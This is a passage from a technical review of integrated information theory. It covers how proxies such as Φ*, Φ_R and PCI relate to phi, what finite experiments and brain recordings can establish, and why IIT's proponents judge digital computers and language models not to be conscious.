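Much of this agreement came from easy cases. Many networks had a peak Φ of exactly 0, because a cut could divide them without loss, or exactly 1, which usually meant a simple one-way loop. Without these networks, the correlation fell to 0.70 for state differentiation and Φ*, and to 0.62 for signal complexity, while the correlations for PyPhi's shortcuts hardly changed. Φ* was also high for a cluster of networks with low Φ. Nilsen and colleagues suggest that one reason is that Φ* removes links in both directions at once, so a network whose signals run only one way can have a high Φ* even though its Φ is zero.

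For most of the faster measures, a low score reliably indicated a low peak Φ, but networks with high scores varied widely in peak Φ. Such a measure could help rule out high Φ or compare groups of networks, but it can't establish that a particular network has high Φ.

The conditions were also favourable because the time series included runs from every possible starting state, which no brain recording can cover. These runs would have revealed the wiring of the loop that looks unintegrated when left alone. Earlier work on simulated agents built from a wider range of logic gates had found lower correlations, and Nilsen and colleagues think the difference in units is the likely reason. If so, the 0.82 correlation for small threshold networks may not hold for other kinds of network.

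### Comparisons among the measures

Mediano, Seth and Barrett did not compute phi itself. They asked whether six measures behave alike on networks of eight units with continuous, noisy, linear activity. The six included stochastic interaction, Φ* and Φ_G, as well as integrated synergy (what the parts predict only jointly) and causal density (the average flow of information between pairs of units). The remaining one was the whole-minus-sum measure,

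$$I(X;X')-\sum_i I(M_i;M_i').$$

This last measure can be negative. In the alternating two-unit loop, the whole predicts one bit about its next state, and so does each unit. The formula subtracts the same bit twice, which gives 1 − 2 = −1.

No two measures behaved alike in every test. In a two-unit system, Mediano and colleagues increased the correlation between the noise reaching the two units but kept their connections fixed. Stochastic interaction grew without limit, Φ_G stayed constant, and the whole-minus-sum measure became negative. Φ*, synergy and causal density fell to zero. A researcher applying stochastic interaction to a recording could therefore mistake a shared outside input for integration.

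The measures agreed better when ranking six different wirings. All of them put the fully connected network last, and four put a one-way ring first, although two networks designed for a high whole-minus-sum value overtook the ring when coupling was weaker. The ring's high rank is a problem for using these measures as stand-ins for phi, since one-way loops are the trivial networks that Nilsen and colleagues removed. In the six-unit examples of IIT 4.0, a one-way ring also had far fewer distinctions and relations than a lattice. Mediano and colleagues recommended Φ*, synergy and causal density for further development because these responded to both the integration and the independence of the parts.

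### Tests against IIT 4.0

These comparisons concern older versions of the theory, and a good match with the Φ of IIT 3.0 is weak evidence of a match with the two quantities that replaced it. Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024) made one of the few comparisons with IIT 4.0 in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*. They trained simulated agents with two, three or four internal units to steer along a track without touching its walls, using 1,000 agents of each size. They then calculated Φ from IIT 3.0, both Φ and φ_s from IIT 4.0, and two simpler quantities. The first was the total correlation among the variables in the agent's internal model. The second was the sum, over all units, of how much the other units' past reveals about a unit's next state beyond what its own past and the agent's actions reveal.

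The new Φ correlated more strongly with φ_s and the old Φ than with the two simpler quantities. Langer and colleagues regard even a weak correlation as a sign of consistency because the definitions differ so much. But a weak correlation gives little support for using the simpler quantities in place of Φ, especially since all the agents learned the same task and had at most four units.

No comparison on the scale of the 2019 study seems to exist for IIT 4.0, but repeating that study with φ_s would be practical for small networks. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports that calculating φ_s exactly requires 150 cuts for four units and 1,061 for five.

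Such a test would have to cover many states, because a single state can give no information about the wiring. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) analyses noisy networks in which each unit takes its input from one unit. When all units are on, rearranging the connections does not change the probabilities of the next state. One rearrangement splits a single ring into two separate rings, which reduces φ_s to zero, but a measure based only on what follows the all-on state would not detect the difference.

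### Φ_R in cultured neurons

Researchers still use measures of this kind on living tissue. In *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks*, Mayama, Akita and colleagues (2025) grew neurons on electrode arrays and stimulated them in patterns that depended on two hidden signals. In 27 experiments on 12 cultures, each with 100 sessions of 256 trials, the neurons came to respond differently to the two signals.

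The measure was Φ_R, which repairs the whole-minus-sum measure by adding back the information it subtracts twice:

$$\Phi_R=I(X;X')-\sum_i I(M_i;M_i')+\min_{i,j} I(M_i;M_j').$$

For the alternating loop this gives −1 + 1 = 0. Mayama and colleagues calculated Φ_R for pairs of electrodes and used the values as link weights in a graph. The weight of a cut is then the sum of the weights of the links it crosses, so standard graph algorithms can find the minimum cut in polynomial time. Because it uses only pairwise values, the method cannot detect integration that exists only among three or more electrodes together.

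The total for the most integrated group rose in the early sessions, then fell or levelled off. It correlated strongly (0.89 on average) with Bayesian surprise, an estimate of how much each stimulus changed the network's implicit beliefs about the signals. The correlation with the accuracy of those beliefs was only 0.38. Part of the strong correlation may simply arise because Bayesian surprise rose with the variety of the neurons' responses, and electrodes with more varied responses also tended to belong to the integrated core.

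Mayama and colleagues call their measure a proxy and don't claim to have measured phi or found evidence of consciousness. Their result shows that Φ_R changes as cultured neurons learn, but not whether phi does.

### Proxies or approximations

In *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) object to claims that researchers have applied approximations of Φ to experimental data, and cite a 2022 article by Tononi and colleagues as an example. The co-authors include Barrett, Seth and Mediano, who know these measures well.

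Barrett and colleagues count one quantity as an approximation of another only if both are well defined and there is a known limit on how far apart they can be. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's for the path of a rocket, because physicists can calculate the largest possible error. Gross domestic product is only a proxy for a country's standard of living, because no formula connects the two. Barrett and colleagues argue that every measure used on brain data is a proxy, including the perturbational complexity index, the most successful of them. They add that Φ is not well defined for a brain, so no estimate can be close to it. Calling a proxy an approximation makes the evidence for IIT look stronger than it is.

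By these conditions, Φ*, stochastic interaction and Φ_R are proxies, but "cut one" can fairly be called an approximation in small model networks, where Φ is well defined and cut one can't underestimate it. The exact Φ of any one candidate system can't exceed that of the complex, so the true value lies between the exact Φ of the whole network and the cut one estimate. "No new concepts" has no such guarantee, despite its correlation of 0.999.

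Nilsen, Juel and William Marshall, a Wisconsin researcher who helped develop PyPhi, argued for developing both approximations and heuristic measures of Φ. They also distinguish between the two, which is close to the distinction that Barrett and colleagues want. An experiment that uses a substitute for Φ tests IIT only to the extent that the substitute tracks Φ, so they treat agreement in small networks as a minimum requirement. They don't claim that it guarantees agreement in large ones.

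They propose extending cut one from whole systems to single mechanisms, where PyPhi has many more partitions to search. They also suggest looking for the smallest set of units whose Φ is close to that of the complex. For recorded data, they recommend measures that combine results from many subsets of units, because existing measures treat the system only as a whole and ignore its composition. Barrett and colleagues would still call such a measure a proxy when applied to a brain, even if it performed well on six units. They would do so until a revised theory defined Φ for brains.

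## What can be said about brains and AI systems without computing phi

Running time is one of the reasons nobody can compute the phi of a brain, and the easiest to quantify. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. If each is either on or off, the network has 2³⁰² possible states, and a transition probability matrix with one column per neuron has 302 × 2³⁰² entries, about 2.5 × 10⁹³.

Sparse wiring shrinks the table. A neuron with 20 inputs needs only 2²⁰ entries, because the other neurons don't directly affect it. If every neuron had 20 inputs, the table would have about 317 million entries and fit on a laptop. But for the full network alone, IIT 3.0 would still require finding the least damaging of 2³⁰² − 2 one-way cuts, and IIT 4.0 allows far more partitions. The strong-connectivity theorem rules out many smaller candidate systems, but searching through the cuts of the remaining ones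 is still infeasible.

A better algorithm might one day solve this problem. In *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, Barrett and Mediano (2019) instead asked whether Φ has a definite value for a real physical system.

### Grain, memory and continuous variables

Treating a neuron as a unit with two states was a choice. One could also start from ion channels or groups of neurons, count spikes instead of recording on and off, or use steps of one millisecond or a hundred. Under IIT, a system's consciousness doesn't depend on who is looking, so an observer can't choose this level of detail, called the grain. The correct grain is the one with the most integrated information, and finding it adds another search to the others. There are 115,975 ways to sort just ten units into groups. A group of four two-state units has 16 joint states, and there are 65,534 ways to label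 some of them "on" and the rest "off". A real neuron can also be divided further, down to its particles. According to Barrett and colleagues, nobody has investigated how to carry out such a search.

Tononi's group has proposed a rule that limits which groups of small units can count as one larger unit. As Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, the group itself must meet a modified version of IIT's conditions, including having irreducible causal power of its own. They reason that a system can't get this kind of power from components that lack it. The rule excludes arbitrary groupings, such as two unrelated neurons. But applying it means calculating integrated information for each proposed group, and the calculation must start from a known bottom level.

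A separate problem is that PyPhi's table can't represent memory, which brain activity has at many levels, from EEG signals to the currents through ion channels. A coarse description can have memory even when the underlying process has none. In Barrett and Mediano's example, a quantity S moves up or down by one at random at each step, and a unit is on whenever S is above a threshold. If the unit is on now, the probability that it will be on at the next step is 1/2 if S is just one above the threshold, and 1 if S is any higher. The unit's present state isn't enough to tell which case holds, though its history would provide some evidence. IIT would normally weight all possible values of S equally, but that is impossible here because there are infinitely many. Barrett and Mediano argue that because Φ is a maximum over all grains, a single grain of this kind leaves Φ undefined for the whole system.

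This conclusion seems too strong for a system whose finest level has finitely many states and no memory. Weighting those states equally would supply the missing probabilities, much as PyPhi already replaces unknown inputs with noise. IIT comes close to assuming such a level, since Albantakis and colleagues say one should ideally start from the smallest units one can observe and manipulate. The objection is much stronger if nature has no such level, and Barrett and colleagues note that the most successful theories in physics describe continuous fields. They also reject two proposed repairs. Weighting all past histories equally doesn't always give a stable value as the history gets longer, as with the random walk. Using whole future trajectories still provides no distribution for the parts whose state is unknown.

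Continuous variables without fixed limits, such as membrane voltage, are a third problem because IIT can't weight all their values equally. One can divide the voltage into discrete steps, but the number of steps is then part of the grain, and it is uncertain whether integrated information stays bounded as the steps get finer. If it doesn't, no grain has the highest value, so the theory can't select one. Barrett and Mediano also objected that IIT 3.0 had no principled reason for its distance measure. The intrinsic difference, the measure used in IIT 4.0, is meant to address this objection.

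### What a finite experiment can establish

Suppose that these questions are settled and the system is a handful of binary units without memory. Somebody still has to measure how the units behave. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, Diaoxuan He, Linqian Wu and colleagues work out when a finite number of trials can establish a claim such as "φ_s is above 0.5". They define D* as the information per trial that separates the true network from the closest network for which the claim is false, under the best possible choice of experiments. If D* is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim. Otherwise, an experimenter who accepts a probability α of asserting a false claim needs on average at least

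$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials.

If the experimenter sees only inputs and outputs, D* can be zero. He, Wu and colleagues construct a recurrent network of four noisy parity units (each tends to come on if an odd number of its inputs were on) with a φ_s of 0.28, and a feed-forward chain with a φ_s of zero. At the delay they test, both networks respond to every input with the same probabilities. He, Wu and colleagues also prove that for any recurrent network and any chosen delay, there is a feed-forward network with the same response probabilities. Recording a single internal unit is enough to tell the two example networks apart, with expected odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

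Partial recordings are much less useful for measuring φ_s itself. If the experimenter never records one unit of a four-unit network, networks with φ_s anywhere from 0 to 1.13 can produce identical data. Any valid 95% confidence interval must then have an expected width of at least 1.02, however much data of the same kind the experimenter collects. The largest possible φ_s for four units is 1.21.

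Even with complete access to a network, a difficulty remains because a tiny change in the network can make φ_s jump. This happens because IIT 4.0 chooses the cut with the lowest loss per possible connection but reports that cut's total loss. Suppose one cut severs 3 connections at a loss of 0.30 and another severs 12 at a loss of 1.21. The first has the lower ratio, so φ_s is 0.30. If a tiny change in the network lowers the second loss to 1.19, the second cut has the lower ratio and φ_s jumps to 1.19. He, Wu and colleagues found 849 jumps in 400 random four-unit networks, and 99% of them changed φ_s by at least a quarter.

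Close to such a jump, a claim can take many trials to establish even if it is true by a wide margin. In one family of networks, φ_s exceeds 0.5 by about 0.39 right up to the jump, while D* falls as 0.594h², where h is the distance to the jump in the network's parameters. With α = 0.05, the minimum number of trials is about 50,000 at h = 0.01 and 5 million at h = 0.001. Away from the jumps, it is practical to establish that φ_s exceeds some value. A test designed for one parity network established that φ_s was above 1.004 after a median of 39,000 observed transitions, but the network had four units, the grain was given, and the experimenter could set every unit.

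### What recordings from brains can test

No experiment on a living brain comes close to meeting those conditions. Leung, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal*, applied IIT 3.0 to recordings from fruit flies and found that the structure of integrated information collapsed under anaesthesia, a change in the direction IIT predicts.

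The main objection is that a recording can't supply the transition table IIT requires, because it covers only the states the brain happens to visit and can make a shared outside input look like a connection. If one hidden unit out of four can leave φ_s almost undetermined, we can learn little about a fly's own phi from a table based on a few signals from its brain. At most, the table gives the phi of a small model fitted to those signals. The collapse is still evidence that anaesthesia changes how the signals depend on one another, but a theory without phi could predict that too.

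The perturbational complexity index (PCI) avoids part of this problem because researchers intervene by stimulating the cortex with a magnetic pulse. They then measure how varied the electrical response is across the scalp. In deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in some patients with brain injuries, the response stays close to the stimulated area and looks much the same at every electrode. In conscious people it spreads further and varies more. The index is reliably lower in deep sleep and anaesthesia than in wakeful rest, and clinicians can use it to assess patients who can't respond. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi call the measures behind this test crude proxies for φ_s, but also the most sensitive and specific test of consciousness available for such patients.

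PCI's success supports the broad idea that consciousness needs activity that is both widespread and varied, but it doesn't confirm the formula for phi. The index is only a proxy, and one pulse is very far from setting every neuron to every state, as computing phi would require. Barrett and colleagues count six basic properties of experience in IIT, of which proxies like PCI reflect at most two, information and integration. Global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that mental content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, arguably predicts the same results. IIT deserves credit for inspiring PCI, but someone could accept the broad idea and reject everything PyPhi calculates.

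The Cogitate Consortium tried to test IIT against global neuronal workspace theory. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*, and Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Proponents of both theories agreed on the criteria for success in advance. The study used brain scans, magnetic recordings and electrodes inside the skull, with 256 participants in all. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), neither theory's central prediction was fully confirmed. The study found neither the sustained synchronisation that IIT predicted within the posterior cortex, at the back of the brain, nor the burst of prefrontal activity that workspace theory predicted for when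 the stimulus disappeared.

Neither of these predictions requires a value of phi. IIT's proponents expect the complex to lie mainly in the posterior cortex because its neurons form a dense lattice, and they conjecture that such a lattice has an enormous Φ. The prediction also assumes that such a complex shows up as lasting synchronisation. A failed prediction could therefore mean that phi is not consciousness, that the complex is somewhere else, or that synchronisation is a poor sign of the complex. The experiment can't distinguish between these because nobody can calculate where the complex is. Other tests that rely on location or timing will have the same problem. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further experiments planned on monkeys and mice.

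IIT also makes a more distinctive prediction, that silent neurons contribute to experience as long as they can fire. Disabling silent neurons should therefore change the experience, even though the activity stays the same. This prediction again concerns whether the neurons have causal power, so it doesn't require a value of phi.

In 2025, a group of critics who signed as "IIT-Concerned" and a group led by Tononi argued in print over whether IIT is scientific. One long-standing argument about its testability uses the feed-forward twins. Scientists find out whether people are conscious of something mainly by asking them. A feed-forward twin would give the same answers, but IIT holds that it has no experience, so no set of answers could show that IIT is right about the twin. He, Wu and colleagues reply that internal recordings can tell the two systems apart. Such recordings can show which system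 has the higher φ_s, but they can't establish the disputed claim that this system is the conscious one.

This problem may not be specific to IIT. Hoel (2025) argues in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* that many theories based on function also fail formal requirements of falsifiability. Marshall and colleagues, who include Tononi, write that researchers can't reliably test IIT with the measures used in place of phi.

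### Why IIT's proponents think computers are not conscious

IIT's proponents are much more confident about computers than about any region of the brain, although nobody has computed the phi of a real computer either. Their first premise is that the theory applies to physical causes and effects, and so to the hardware. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch compared a simulated brain to a simulated star, which doesn't bend space around the machine. The second premise is that the hardware breaks up into many small complexes. In *Consciousness* (2014), they wrote only that they "suspect" this, because each element of a digital circuit has few inputs and outputs. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) adds that the second premise holds regardless of the software. By 2024, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi wrote that it "can be shown".

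Sparse wiring can't be a sufficient reason, since Mayeux's ring is equally sparse and still forms a single large complex. The argument has to depend on how a computer is organised as a whole.

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, examined this with a model computer small enough to analyse. The computer had 117 binary units and simulated a system of four, P, Q, R and S. Four of its data registers held the current state of the simulation, and other registers stored that system's transition table as a program. A selector circuit combined the two to find the next state, and a clock controlled when the data registers changed. The computer needed eight updates to simulate each update of the original system, and it reproduced the original's sequence of states indefinitely.

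The four units formed a single complex with a high Φ for a system of that size. The computer as a whole had a φ_s of zero and split into 24 complexes, none with a Φ above 6. Findlay and colleagues then reprogrammed it to simulate a different four-unit system. This system's cause-effect structure was very different from the first one's, but the computer's own small structures stayed much the same. If IIT is correct, two systems can do exactly the same thing and differ completely in what they experience.

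PyPhi struggles with a dozen units, but Marshall and colleagues explain that the 117 units could be analysed because signals have to pass through a few central components, and these bottlenecks allow shortcuts in the calculation. The bottlenecks also keep φ_s low.

These calculations cover one small computer, at the level of its individual units. Marshall and colleagues argue, without calculating it, that the computer could be enlarged without limit to simulate any system, including one with human abilities, and would still break up for the same reasons. This is plausible for a machine built on the same plan. But modern AI runs mainly on graphics processors, which perform many operations in parallel, and one would have to analyze such a chip to show that it contains no large complex. If some component of a chip only sends signals or only receives them, the strong-connectivity theorem quickly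 shows that the whole chip has a phi of zero, but there could still be a large complex inside it.

The choice of grain is another weak point, because a computer might have a large complex if one treats whole circuits as single units. Marshall and colleagues reply that the groups that qualify as units don't match the computer's functions, and that the bottlenecks remain at every scale. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, object that starting from hardware elements is already a choice made by an outside observer. The system's own natural units might instead be combinations of hardware variables, such as weighted sums, and one could in principle apply IIT to those.

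Kanai and Ma also question exclusion, the rule that only the grain with the most integrated information counts. Without it, a simulation could support an experience at its own coarse level, regardless of what is true of the transistors running it. They claim only that the verdict on simulations depends on exclusion, not that exclusion is false. This seems right, and no calculation of phi could settle whether exclusion is true, because PyPhi assumes it from the start.

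IIT still allows for conscious machines, since a silicon brain with the causal structure of a human one would count as conscious. Marshall and colleagues propose to study neuromorphic chips, which copy the parallel layout of nervous systems. An engineer can derive such a chip's transition table from its design, which largely removes the measurement problem that blocks progress with brains, but calculating phi still requires the search. These chips lack the bottlenecks that would allow easy shortcuts, so phi is hardest to calculate for the machines that might have a lot of it.

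### Language models

Running PyPhi on a diagram of a language model's neural network, reduced to a few units, wouldn't show what IIT implies about the model. PyPhi would find a single complex with a high Φ in the diagram of P, Q, R and S, but the 117-unit computer that carries out that diagram has a φ_s of zero. The units in a language model's diagram are likewise numbers that a chip stores and overwrites, and the same circuits compute many of them in turn.

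The result would also depend on what the diagram includes. While a standard language model computes its next word, information passes through the layers in one direction, and Albantakis and colleagues confirm that a purely feed-forward system always has a φ_s of zero. But the model then receives its own output as part of its next input, and a diagram that includes this step contains a loop, so the theorem no longer guarantees zero. Under IIT, neither diagram matters, because the chip is the same in both cases.

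Measures such as Φ* or Φ_R do not avoid this problem. Applied to a language model's internal activity, they would describe statistical dependence among the program's variables. Moving the program to a neuromorphic chip could leave the scores unchanged while completely altering the physical phi. Under IIT, the scores would therefore not be evidence for or against consciousness, though they could still help describe how a model processes information.

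He, Wu and colleagues intervened on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters to measure how many attention heads (components that move information between words) suffice to carry an answer. They established 220 of the 223 claims they tested. In one family, three models that recalled facts with at least 99.9% accuracy needed either two or three heads, depending on the model. Researchers can thus learn a good deal about a model's mechanism that its behaviour doesn't reveal. However, these findings describe the program, and under IIT whether a system is conscious depends on the hardware.

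This difference also explains why an assessment of AI consciousness might leave IIT out even if phi were easy to compute. Computational functionalism holds that performing the right computation is enough for consciousness. An assessor who starts from this view can inspect a model's architecture for features such as recurrence or a global workspace, and has no use for a measure that ignores the program. The difficulty of computing phi is then secondary. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to digital consciousness, notes that one can reject functionalism and still accept that a digital system is conscious, provided that its hardware has the right structure. An assessor who takes that position would need to measure the hardware's structure, so the difficulty of computing phi does matter to them.
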